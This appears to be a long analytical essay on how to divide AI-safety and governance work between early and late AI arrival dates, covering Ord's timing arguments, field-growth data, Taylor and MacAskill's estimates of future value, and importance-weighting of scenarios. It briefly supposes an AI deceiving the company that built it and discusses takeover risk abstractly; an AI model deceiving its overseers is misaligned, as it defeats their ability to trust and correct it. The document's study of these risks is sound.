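
With p at 20% and no carry-over, the ratio has to exceed 4. If early work keeps 60% of its value and late work keeps 20%, the last term is a half, and the ratio only has to exceed 2. If both keep the same fraction, however large, carry-over doesn't change the comparison. Carry-over therefore favors short-timelines work only if that work keeps a larger fraction of its value than late work does, so it isn't enough to show that it is "also useful later".

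That difference is hard to estimate. Kuhan's counterexample to the general rule is research that assumes today's methods, which may be worthless if somebody finds a very different way to build AI. Forethought adds that such research would still have a benefit, because the people who did it can move to other problems.

Some work aimed at early arrival could do harm if AI comes late, which would make e negative. Ord told Wiblin that he worries about companies sacrificing their principles to please whoever holds power, and about safety advocates doing the same to please whichever company is ahead. Such a compromise might help in 2028, but by 2036 other people may hold power, and they may hold the compromise against those who made it. If a day spent on such a plan does half as much harm in the late case as a day aimed at that case would do good, e is −0.5, and the required ratio in the example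 rises from 2 to 7.5.

### Ord's reasons to work early or late

In his 2014 essay, Ord gave one main reason to do work later and four reasons to do it sooner.

The reason to wait is that people understand a distant threat less clearly than a close one, so they are more likely to work on the wrong thing. A researcher might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more or that ordinary AI companies would have done the same work anyway.

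Course setting, which means working out the right direction and changing to it, is better done early because every year spent going the wrong way adds to the loss. Self-improvement is any lasting increase in ability that takes little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, and the earlier it comes, the longer people can use it. Growth is work that produces more workers or more money, and Ord thought an hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of work later.

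The last reason is serial depth. Some work has stages that people must complete in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding more people doesn't help much. Ord was least certain about this factor, and the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

An anecdote Ord told Wiblin in 2026 suggests that some preparations need longer. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their bomber fleets, each needed proof that the other had done it. Eventually somebody proposed sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people reach ideas like that after long thought and after political opinion has shifted. He complained that many people who now call verification of an AI treaty impossible have thought about it for less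 than a day.

He also gave rough estimates of these effects. Nearsightedness could make research on specific risks worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much now, a hundredfold difference between the two. The median dates in the survey he used were 25 to 35 years away, so he recommended spending a decade mostly on growth, self-improvement and course setting, then doing more research on specific risks.

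Ord's essay therefore supports half of the postponement argument. Research for a late date can wait, and will probably be better if it does, but recruiting and training the people who will do that research must start early, because their number depends on when the recruiting starts.

Ord allowed exceptions for early research that makes a field respectable or shows which risks are real. A commenter on Ord's essay went further, saying that a movement needs interesting research to gather around if it is to attract people who want to do research, because talk about research attracts people who like to talk. If so, doing research also helps the movement grow. Ord later added a note accepting Cotton-Barratt's argument for doing more research early.

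### What recruitment does to the toy case

The toy case can show how much growth matters. Suppose a year spent on recruitment in the first decade adds k years of work in the second, too late for the early date. The share of the first decade's work that should go to early arrival becomes

p × (1 + B ÷ (k × A))

With the original 500 people and even odds, the share is 100% when k is 1, as before. It falls to 75% when k is 2 and 55% when k is 10. At Ord's figure of 100, it is just above the 50% probability of early arrival.

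So if recruitment multiplies effort strongly enough, it cancels the postponement argument, and effort should again be divided between the dates according to their probabilities. Recruitment can't push the early date's share below its probability. Under this assumption about returns, a very productive recruiter still spends half the decade on the early date, because the late date will already get plenty of work.

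### A movement, a field and a book

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives examples of slow projects that succeeded. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can to encourage other people to give away much of their income, as he planned to do. Seventeen years later more than 10,000 people had joined, and he estimates that their combined impact is thousands of times what his would have been alone. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years before *Broad Timelines* and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

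These cases show that slow projects can have enormous returns, but not that they usually do, because Ord picked cases that had worked. An estimate of the average return would also have to include the organisations that closed and the fields that never formed.

Ord's third example is writing a book. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought artificial general intelligence might be too close. There turned out to be time, and many people working on the largest risks have told him that the book brought them into the work. Afterwards he assumed it really was too late for another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have an effect, which includes finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication and allowing at least a year for people to read and absorb it. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five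 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

The book only has to be 1.25 times as good as a quick project that helps at every date. It would have to be twice as good if, as Greenblatt estimates, there is a 50% chance that AI R&D will be fully automated within five years.

Both figures leave out leverage. Ord acknowledges that safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If early arrival gets a multiplier of 3, as in Levin's example, the quick project scores 20 × 3 + 80 = 140 and the book scores 80. The book is then worth 57% as much as an equally good quick project, so it has to be 1.75 times as good to match it. If early and late arrival are equally likely, it has to be four times as good.

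The 80% is also slightly too high because it is based on the assumption that the book is useless until year five and fully effective from then on. Readers inspired by the book would have one year to act if AI arrived in year six, but ten if it arrived in year fifteen.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He reasons that the best option is often several times better than the second best. In July he told Wiblin that he rejects blanket advice to do only work that pays off in a year or two, and would rather people specialised within a varied portfolio. One of his examples was a European AI project, which would be pointless if AI is two years away but might be the most important thing to build if it is ten years away.

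### Compounding and what reduces it

The growth that makes early arrival relatively neglected is also the strongest reason to start now on work that takes a long time. The table shows growth projected from 2027 to 2035 and 2045 at Forethought's range of rates, with some discounts then applied.

| Yearly growth | Resources after 8 more years | After 18 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times | 5.6 times |
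| 25% | 6.0 times | 55.5 times |
| 10%, with losses | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 25%, with losses | 3.1 times | 12.7 times |
| 25% for eight years, then none | 6.0 times | 6.0 times |

The loss rates are invented. They assume a 5% chance each year that the whole effort collapses, and that another 3% of people and money drifts away to other aims each year. These losses leave almost no growth at the lower rate and remove more than three-quarters of the gain at the higher rate over 18 years. The last row shows the result if the field runs out of people who are easy to recruit, which Ord expected to happen eventually in any movement.

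Forethought says its growth rate can include such risks. The rate already does to some extent, because past growth is net of the people who left. But a record of past growth can only come from a movement that survived, so it is weak evidence about the chance of collapse.

A footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter version of the January note, gives the basis for the range. Todd estimated that the number of people in effective altruism grew by 10% to 20% a year from 2015 to 2020. Committed money rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021, but $16.5 billion of that came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Forethought puts the growth rate without FTX at 24% a year, but growth from $10 billion to $29.5 billion over six years is about 20% a year, so the top of the range may be a little high.

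More than a third of the committed money was lost when FTX collapsed in November 2022. A yearly loss of a few per cent describes that kind of event poorly. Forethought expects much of the safety community's wealth to come from investments in leading AI companies, whose value could crash in an AI winter. An AI winter is also one of the likelier reasons for AI to arrive late, so donors who save for late arrival might have the least money when it happens.

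Crowding is a separate problem, because it can make compounding worthless even if nothing goes wrong. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to everyone's total, then resources that grow at a rate g, in a field whose total effort grows at a rate h, change in value over n years by a factor of

((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))^n

If an investment in the field grows by 25% a year and everyone's effort by 10%, the investment is worth 2.8 times as much after eight years. If both grow at the same rate, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, waiting gains nothing. If the investment grows by 20% and everyone's effort by 25%, the investment becomes far larger but loses more than a quarter of its value over eight years and about half over 18, because everyone's effort grows faster.

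### How fast the field has grown

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits exponential curves to the number of technical AI safety organisations and their staff. The number of organisations has grown by 24% a year and the number of staff by 21%. If staff growth continued at that rate, there would be 4.6 times as many staff after eight years and 31 times as many after 18.

Growth looks different in policy, governance and advocacy, where the analysis counts 45 organisations with 489 staff. Growth seems to have picked up around 2023, but a straight line fits the years from 2010 to 2025 well, which means that the field adds a similar amount each year instead of multiplying. If it went from almost nothing to 45 organisations in 15 years, it added about three a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply the total by only 1.5, and 18 years by 2.2. The number of researchers using the "AI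 governance" tag on Google Scholar has grown faster, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 now. But adding a tag takes a minute, and some of those people may have been doing the same work before.

Research publications have grown fastest. A count that used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences found nine safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025. Two of the three conferences alone accepted 999 in 2026. Safety papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3% of all accepted papers over the whole period. The category is fuzzy, and a lot of safety research never goes to these conferences, so the count is a better guide to how mainstream the subject has become than to how much work is under way.

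It also gives some evidence about crowding. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The dedicated field's share fell from over half to about a sixth, even though it published far more papers. The list of organisations was incomplete, so the true share is somewhat higher. In the formula's terms, h has been larger than g, and a new recruit to the dedicated field makes up a smaller part of the total than before.

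Earlier field-building may have drawn those outside researchers in, in which case their work is part of its return, but the figures don't show whether it did. The crowding is also uneven. Of the 2,328 safety papers from all years, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and only nine are about control, which covers methods for using AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Someone who trains people for a neglected topic can still expect g to exceed h there.

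The growth also relies heavily on one funder. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten. A change in Open Philanthropy's priorities could cause the stagnation shown in the last row of the compounding table.

Some people close to the field think it has invested too little in growth. In January 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum reposted Ord's essay and asked whether the past decade should have had more community growth at the expense of research. One reader answered that good "growth engines" had lost talent and money several times, though only a few people commented, so this is weak evidence. Although Greenblatt wants most people to focus on short timelines, he has also written that building up the community of people concerned with the long-term future is "pretty underdone". He was less sure about programmes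 for undergraduates and high-school students, which take the longest to produce results.

### A test for sorting activities

Two questions sort most preparations. Can people start the activity later without much loss, and does it help if AI comes early?

| | Helps if AI comes early | Helps little if AI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| **Loses little by starting later** | Testing current models: start now, for the early case | Laws for superintelligent agents, governing space: postpone, after a cheap first look |
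| **Loses a lot by starting later** | Recruiting experienced people, working out how to verify a treaty: start first | Doctorates, high-school outreach, AI safety research in China: start now only if the payoff is large enough |

The postponement argument is right about the activities in the top row. Both early and late arrival are reasons to begin the activities at the bottom left, so those need no argument about timelines. Only the activities at the bottom right require a choice between early and late dates. Forethought gives the example of a strong safety community in China, which would probably take many years to build and would matter most if AI arrives late enough for China to lead.

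Whether a project can start "later without much loss" is a matter of degree, which we can estimate roughly. If a project takes a fixed time, delaying it means missing the cases where AI arrives between the original and delayed completion dates. If Ord started his five-year book two years later, it would come too late for arrivals between early 2031 and early 2033. His forecast puts about 30% of the probability between early 2031 and 2038, so roughly 9 percentage points fall in those two years, and the delay would reduce the book's remaining value by about a ninth.

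Delay does more harm to projects whose benefits compound. If a new training programme would grow by 21% a year, starting it two years late leaves it about a third smaller when AI arrives, whatever the date. The exception is a programme that would reach its maximum size long before then, because a late start only means reaching that size two years later. A funder who can afford only one project this year, a training programme or a book, should usually start with the programme if the two look equally good and the programme's growth is likely to last.

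Whether to begin either one still depends on the forecast. For someone who shares Ord's forecast, a five-year project only has to be moderately better than the quick alternatives. It has to be four times as good for someone who gives AI even odds of arriving within five years and triples the weight of early arrival. A new academic field might be that much better, but most doctorates probably wouldn't be.

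## What is at stake at each arrival date

Lowering the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point may not be worth the same in 2027 as in 2035. Its value depends on how good the future would be without a takeover, and that could vary with the arrival date. Neither Levin's multipliers nor Cotton-Barratt's models have a separate term for this.

In a January note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill set aside how likely each date is and compare only the leverage of work aimed at scenarios where AI R&D is automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Taylor is a research fellow at Forethought, and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can with Toby Ord.

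### Two ways to improve the future

Taylor and MacAskill divide useful work into two kinds. Some work makes AI takeover less likely, and they call its benefit takeover impact. Other work makes the future better if AI does not take over, for instance by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. They call that benefit trajectory impact. Each is a product:

takeover impact = rise in the chance of avoiding takeover × value of a future without takeover

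trajectory impact = rise in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

A future after AI takeover has a value of 0, and the best achievable future has a value of 1. The authors assume that nobody can change how good a future after takeover would be.

A project with both effects gains the sum of the two products, as long as one of them uses the new chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose a project raises that chance from 60% to 62% and the value of a future without takeover from 0.20 to 0.21. The first change adds 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, and the second adds 0.62 × 0.01 = 0.0062. The second adds more, even though it looks smaller, because most futures in this example avoid takeover but few of those are very good.

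The idea comes from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which multiplied the chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe by the value of the future if we do. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* gives an example with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would then add 2% of the best future's value, and making every surviving future ideal would add 72%, 36 times as much. Raising the value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. MacAskill accepts that it is far less clear how to raise the value, and considers this the strongest argument against his view.

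The January note lets both factors change with the arrival date.

### Why a later future might be better or worse

Taylor and MacAskill expected the future to look better if AI came later, because early arrival seemed chaotic. One reason is that a later AI would probably improve more slowly after automating its own development. AI could improve itself by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Writing better software is the fastest of these and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early intelligence explosion would run mostly on software. A late one would depend more on factories, which take longer to build. Slower progress would give institutions more warning and more time to work out what to do, with help from AI that is still under human control.

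Later arrival also allows eight to 18 more years of progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions. Governments could get used to AI at roughly its current level before anything stronger appeared. The authors think the extra time would help overall, though only weakly, because misinformation and the means to make biological weapons would also spread during those years.

Two considerations favour early arrival. If the years just before superintelligence are unusually dangerous, because of engineered pandemics or war between great powers, it is better to have fewer of them. China is also more likely to lead if AI comes late, and the authors think a Chinese lead would be much more likely to leave power with very few people. They had not fully appreciated this effect until they tried to quantify it.

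### Four probabilities for each date

For the estimate, the authors assume that nearly all the expected value lies in "near-best" futures, so the value of the future is roughly the chance of reaching one. Four things have to go right, and each probability in the table assumes that AI does not take over and that the earlier rows have gone well:

- Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
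- No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war, kills everyone or does lasting damage to civilisation.
- Enough people with influence start with values that careful reflection would turn into very good ones.
- That reflection succeeds, and groups with different values manage to strike bargains. It could fail if people fixed their values too early, suppressed important ideas or fell for ideas that corrupted their judgement.

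A fifth factor covers anything else that could prevent a near-best future. The authors had no strong view on how it varied over time, so they set it to 1 for every date.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
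| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reflection and bargaining succeed | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's published figure for 2045 is 0.14, but the factors above it multiply to 0.157 (0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40). Rounding can't explain the gap, because the product would be at least 0.151 even if all four percentages had been rounded up. The product would be 0.14 if the third factor were 50% instead of 55%, so Taylor may have revised that factor without updating the total, but that is a guess. MacAskill's figure for 2045 is also off, by a much smaller amount.

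After the correction, both authors still rank 2035 first and 2045 last, although MacAskill's figures for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal. Late arrival does look less bad on Taylor's numbers, because the future after a 2035 arrival is now worth 75% more than after a 2045 arrival, down from 93% in the published figures.

Taylor also explains where the first row comes from. A country has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead is large enough to dominate all its rivals. Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of such an advantage for arrival in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if China gets it. For the United States, Taylor puts the chance of such an advantage at 85%, 55% and 35%, and the risk of a coup if it gets one at 22%, 10% and 7%. The total risk for 2027 is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table.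 The same calculation gives just under 80% for 2035 and about 73% for 2045, slightly below the 75% in the table.

### How much more work on 2027 must achieve

Let R be the number of percentage points by which a piece of work lowers takeover risk if AI arrives at the date it is aimed at, and V the value of a future without takeover. Work aimed at 2027 has more impact than work aimed at 2035 if

R(2027) × V(2027) > R(2035) × V(2035)

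which means that

R(2027) ÷ R(2035) > V(2035) ÷ V(2027)

The right-hand side is 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill, so work on 2027 has to cut takeover risk by 29% or 54% more than work on 2035 would. (The unrounded products give 31% and 56%.) For example, if a researcher could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case, the same effort would have to lower it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

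That threshold is low compared with most of the advantages people claim for early arrival. Under the p(1−p) rule, a takeover risk of 20% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late gives a ratio of 1.8, which is enough to pass it. Levin's multiplier of 3 would fall to about 2.3 or 1.9 if it measured only risk reduction and the years 2029–36 resembled Forethought's 2035 case. Starting work would still beat the master's degree, because that requires a multiplier of only 1.2.

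The adjustment can still change a plan. The small research group with 100 days of work gave 43 to early arrival, 36 to middle and 21 to late. If its only aim is to lower takeover risk, it should also multiply each weight by the value of the future at that date. The split becomes 41, 44 and 15 days with Taylor's corrected numbers, and 36, 47 and 17 with MacAskill's. In both cases, the middle date gets the most time instead of the early one.

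For Ord's forecast, the effect depends on how late the later arrivals are. Risk and predictability together gave a leverage ratio of 4.2, just above the 4 needed for early arrival to get half the attention under his forecast. If all later arrivals resembled the 2035 case, the ratio would fall to 3.2 on Taylor's numbers and 2.7 on MacAskill's, and early arrival would get less than half. If half of them resembled the 2045 case instead, the ratio would be 4.1 on Taylor's numbers and 3.3 on MacAskill's, because the low value of a 2045 future would offset much of the high value of a 2035 one.

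The note appeared while effective altruists were already arguing about whether they neglected later dates. In *Propose a debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) had invited users of the effective altruism forum to suggest statements for a week of debate. Ord suggested his own complaint that effective altruists were giving too little weight to longer timelines. When another user thought the movement's median forecast was fine, Ord replied that even with a correct median, people were doing too little for the half of cases that fall after it. A commenter on Forethought's note agreed that medium and long timelines were badly neglected, perhaps because of social biases.

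Forethought's estimate supports only part of that complaint. It raises the value of preventing takeover in 2035 but lowers it in 2045, so someone who accepts the estimate would shift effort from early arrival scenarios to those in the mid-2030s, but not much later.

### Researchers, funders and people improving the future

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet the threshold for 2027, and recommend that they focus on short timelines. They are less convinced that funders would meet it, and advise them to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

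The paper does not estimate how much risk either group could remove, so only one of the two factors in its first product has numbers. The four-project model of lead times gives a rough estimate of the other. From December 2026, the end of 2027 is one year away and the end of 2035 is nine. Someone whose projects all take a year or less has 6.0 times as much leverage at the earlier date if other people's effort grows by 25% a year, and 2.1 times as much if it grows by 10%. Both ratios are above 1.54. For a funder who has to spread money over all four projects, the ratio is 2.0 with the faster growth and 0.7 with the slower. The model's inputs are invented, but its results agree with the paper's conclusion that the direct worker should usually choose 2027 and that the funder's choice is much less clear.

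Money also has a use in a slow transition that it may not have in a fast one. If AI systems stay at about human level and under human control for some time, a funder can use them as researchers and run as many as it can afford. They would all be equally skilled, and nobody would have to find, interview or train them. In Forethought's 2027 case, there is little time to use such workers before superintelligence arrives. But in a slow transition, governments and companies could buy the same labour. The authors expect them to be spending more on the problem by then, which would make each extra dollar from a charitable funder matter less.

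For people who want to improve the future after takeover is avoided, the advice is to focus on long timelines, such as 2045. Their work matters only if there is no takeover. Suppose the risk of takeover is 50% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late. An improvement to the future then counts in half of the early cases and nine-tenths of the late ones, so it is worth 1.8 times as much if AI comes late. The same risks favour early dates for work against takeover, which is 2.8 times as valuable if AI comes early under the p(1−p) rule.

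This recommendation is weaker for anyone who thinks takeover is unlikely. If the risk is 5% at the early date and 2% at the late date, the late date has an advantage of only 3%. The choice then depends on how much people can improve the future at each date, which the authors can't tell. They expect to understand the problems better after another decade or two, because researchers have only recently begun to study some of them, such as coups carried out with AI, in depth. But they also expect the safety community to lose influence over the leading projects, especially if a government takes over AI development or the lead passes to China. With risks of 20% and 10%, the early date would be better if the achievable improvement were more than 11% smaller at the late date.

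Greenblatt said this was the counterargument to his position that he had most sympathy for. The argument is that a large share of all work should go to making the future better, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes later. In March he accepted neither claim but was very uncertain about both.

The first step depends partly on how good the future will be by default, and Taylor and MacAskill differ widely on this. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding takeover in the 2027 case. Raising the value of the future by 0.01 if takeover is avoided is then worth 0.008. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0021 on Taylor's numbers and 0.00044 on MacAskill's, so the rise in value is worth about four times as much as the cut in risk for Taylor and 18 times as much for MacAskill. MacAskill therefore has a stronger reason to work on the quality of the future, and through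 that to favour late dates, than the similar rankings in the table suggest. The comparison doesn't show that a rise of 0.01 is achievable, and from MacAskill's starting point of 0.044 it would make the future almost a quarter better.

### What the estimate depends on

Taylor called the numbers in the last three rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about the fourth row. They also warned that 2027 could easily have come first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They thought the idea of including the value of the future mattered more than the numbers.

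Most of the difference in value between arrival dates comes from the last two rows, the least certain ones, which are judgements about people's values and how well people will reflect on them. If these rows were the same at every date, a 2035 future would be worth only 4% more than a 2027 one by Taylor's estimates and 6% more by MacAskill's.

The authors say early arrival looks worse because it carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. Some of that effect appears in the third row of their numbers, since a world run by 100 people passes the first test, but those 100 may not include anyone with good enough values. If Taylor's estimate of the risk of a coup in the United States were 10% for 2027, the same as for 2035, the advantage of 2035 would fall from 31% to 15% with the other rows unchanged.

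Taylor and MacAskill also agree about 2045 for different reasons. Taylor lowers reflection and bargaining the most, from 55% in 2035 to 40% in 2045, partly out of concern that harmful ideas created with AI will spread. MacAskill hardly changes that estimate, because an authoritarian state's control over information might protect people from such ideas. He lowers good enough values the most, since he thinks they are much less likely if China dominates. Their matching rankings are not independent, because they work together and MacAskill credits Taylor with the argument about information control.

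The estimate also assumes that a future that is peaceful and free, but run by people with mediocre values, is worth almost nothing compared with the best. Many people would disagree. Suppose such a future is worth half as much as the best one, so that a world that passes the first two tests but fails either of the others still scores 0.5. The advantage of 2035 over 2027 then shrinks to 10% for Taylor and 9% for MacAskill. On this view, the arrival date barely affects the value of preventing takeover, and the choice of date again depends on probability and risk reduction.

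The assumption about China drew the sharpest reply. A LessWrong commenter couldn't see why anyone should expect the United States to lose its lead, and called this a major premise that the note left almost entirely unexplained. That is a little unfair, since the authors do give reasons. Chinese companies might overtake Western ones, China might learn to make advanced chips at home, and a late intelligence explosion would depend more on building factories quickly, which China may do better. Forethought has also discussed on its podcast why authoritarian governments might have an advantage when AI drives very rapid industrial growth. But none of this explains the specific figures of 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045.

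The results depend heavily on those figures. Suppose China's chance of a decisive advantage stays at 10% at every date, and anything above 10% that Taylor assigned to China goes to the United States instead. Taylor's first row then rises to about 88% for 2035 and 90% for 2045, and the products become 0.30 and 0.19. A 2045 future is still worth less than a 2027 one, whose product is 0.21. But expectations about China also lower the third and fourth rows for 2045. If those rows were the same as for 2035, the product for 2045 would also be 0.30, and 2045 would tie with 2035 for the highest product instead of having the lowest. That adjustment is probably too large, because Taylor had other reasons for the low fourth row. Still, a planner who expects the United States to stay ahead has much less reason to discount work on preventing takeover in the 2040s.

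## Whether an argument about allocating work also applies to writing scenarios

Levin, Greenblatt and Forethought all ask what people should work on. Work can help even if nobody hears about it, but a scenario helps only if somebody reads it and then does something differently. A scenario writer who borrows their multipliers therefore assumes that writing about AI arriving in 2028 does good in the same way as work aimed at that date. Readers may also treat a set of scenarios as evidence about when AI will arrive, though few people would infer that from how a researcher spends their time.

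### The value of one more scenario

The value of adding a scenario set at a given date is roughly

value = probability of the date × chance that reading it changes a decision × gain from that change if AI arrives then

This is the weighting formula with leverage replaced by two factors, the chance of changing a decision and the gain from changing it. The arguments for favouring early arrival, such as neglectedness, are mostly about the gain. The chance of changing a decision probably falls quickly as scenarios about the same date accumulate, because someone who has just read one story about AI arriving in 2028 learns less from the next.

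Suppose a writer shares the beliefs of the small research group with 100 days of work. They give early arrival a 20% chance, middle 50% and late 30%, and think a changed decision gains three times as much if AI comes early. Suppose also that the first scenario about any date changes the decisions of 10% of readers, and that each further scenario about that date has half the effect of the one before. The table gives the value per 100 readers, where one unit is the gain from one changed decision about the middle or late date if AI arrives then.

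| Scenario about that date | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Fifth | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The writer should start with an early scenario, which is consistent with the case for favouring early dates. But a second early scenario adds only as much value as a first late one, and a fifth adds an eighth as much. The best set of four has two early scenarios, one middle and one late, with a total value of 17, compared with 11.25 for four early ones.

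I am guessing that each early scenario has half the effect of the one before. If the fifth early scenario had one-fifth of the first one's effect instead of one-sixteenth, it would be worth 1.2, still less than half the value of the first late scenario. For the fifth to be worth more than the late one, each early scenario would need to have at least 84% of the effect of the one before.

The forecast can reverse this result. Someone who gives early arrival 60% and late arrival 10% would value the first late scenario at 1.0 and the fifth early one at 1.1, even if each added early scenario is worth half the one before. A writer who shares the AI Futures Project's November forecast could therefore defend a set of almost entirely early scenarios, but would have to cite the forecast as well as leverage.

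Two scenarios with the same date can cover different events. In one, a company might discover that its AI is deceiving it, while in the other, China might steal the model. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) tested whether such differences mattered when it built a set of AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025. It grouped similar futures and asked whether changing one feature, such as the availability of powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), would alter what the scenario meant for decisions. If not, it merged the variation into another scenario. An additional early scenario that passes this test may have nearly as much effect as the first.

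Scenarios that other people have published also count. For a reader who already knows *AI 2027*, a new group's first branch with an early arrival date is at least the second they have come across.

Writing scenarios also takes time. CFG worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to revise them along the way, for example to cover new Chinese models. A project of the same length that began in December 2026 would finish in August 2027. If AI arrived at the end of that year, readers would have four months to act on it. A short memo would avoid most of this delay but might persuade fewer people.

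An early scenario can also do harm if AI comes later. Ord thinks most people hear a named year as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened, and he worries that they will then dismiss whoever named it. In the example, the first early scenario is worth 6.0 and the first late one 3.0. AI does not arrive early in 80% of cases, so the late scenario would be the better choice if lost credibility did more than 3.75 worth of harm in each of those cases. Premature safety research carries less of this risk, because few people outside the field will have read it.

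### Sampling where it matters, then correcting

Statisticians have a standard method for studying unlikely cases more closely than their probability alone would justify. Suppose an engineer wants to know the average yearly flood damage in a valley. A large flood comes in 1% of years and does £100 million of damage, and other years have none. Simulating years at random would waste most of the effort on years without a flood, so the engineer makes half the simulated years flood years. The average across the simulated years is then £50 million, which is far too high. To correct it, the engineer multiplies the damage in each flood year by 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, which gives the correct average, £1 million.

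This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the true probability of case x, q(x) is how often the sample includes it, and f(x) is the quantity of interest, then

average of f = Σ q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × f(x)

The two q(x) terms cancel, so the method gives the right average whichever cases are sampled more often. The estimate is most precise when q(x) is proportional to p(x) multiplied by the size of f(x). Replacing f(x) with leverage gives leverage-weighted allocation. Writing extra early scenarios is therefore analogous to a sound statistical method, as long as someone then weights each scenario by p(x)/q(x).

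Suppose four scenarios in a set of ten depict early arrival dates, which have a total probability of 15%. Early dates make up 40% of the set, so the ratio of their probability to their share is 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.375, and each early scenario should count for 3.75% instead of 10%. The other six share the remaining 85%, or about 14.2% each, so a later scenario should count for nearly four times as much as an early one. A reader who gave every scenario equal weight would put the chance of early arrival at 40%.

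The error can change a decision. Suppose policy A works in all four early scenarios and one later one, while policy B works in four later scenarios and no early ones. If every scenario counts equally, A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 40% chance. With the right weights, A has a 29% chance and B has a 57% chance.

A reader can also count leverage twice if the writer has already added early branches because early decisions matter more. A reader who takes 40% as the probability of early dates and then triples their weight, as Levin did, gives them two-thirds of the attention. Applying the same multiplier to 15% would give them 35%.

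Reweighting can make a late scenario count for more, but only if the set includes one. Including only one is not much better. In a set of nine early scenarios and one late one, with the same 15% probability of early arrival, the late scenario would carry 85% of the weight. The reader's view of most of the future would then depend on one story, including details the writer may have chosen for colour.

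The comparison with statistics is loose in one respect, because the engineer draws many flood years at random, whereas a writer invents a few futures and picks the interesting ones. Correcting the weights removes the bias in how often each date appears, but not any bias in what happens at that date. If all four early scenarios end in catastrophe because catastrophe makes a better story, early arrival will still look hopeless, even with a weight of 3.75% each.

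### What readers infer from the branches they see

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had been champion the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record.

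Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. If the same is true of AI scenarios, picturing a story will make it seem more likely to readers even if the writer never argues that it is.

How often people read about something may also matter. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a comparison of coverage in two American newspapers with the public's estimates of how many people die from various causes. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. People's estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. This does not prove that the coverage caused the errors in people's estimates, because editors may print what readers already consider important.

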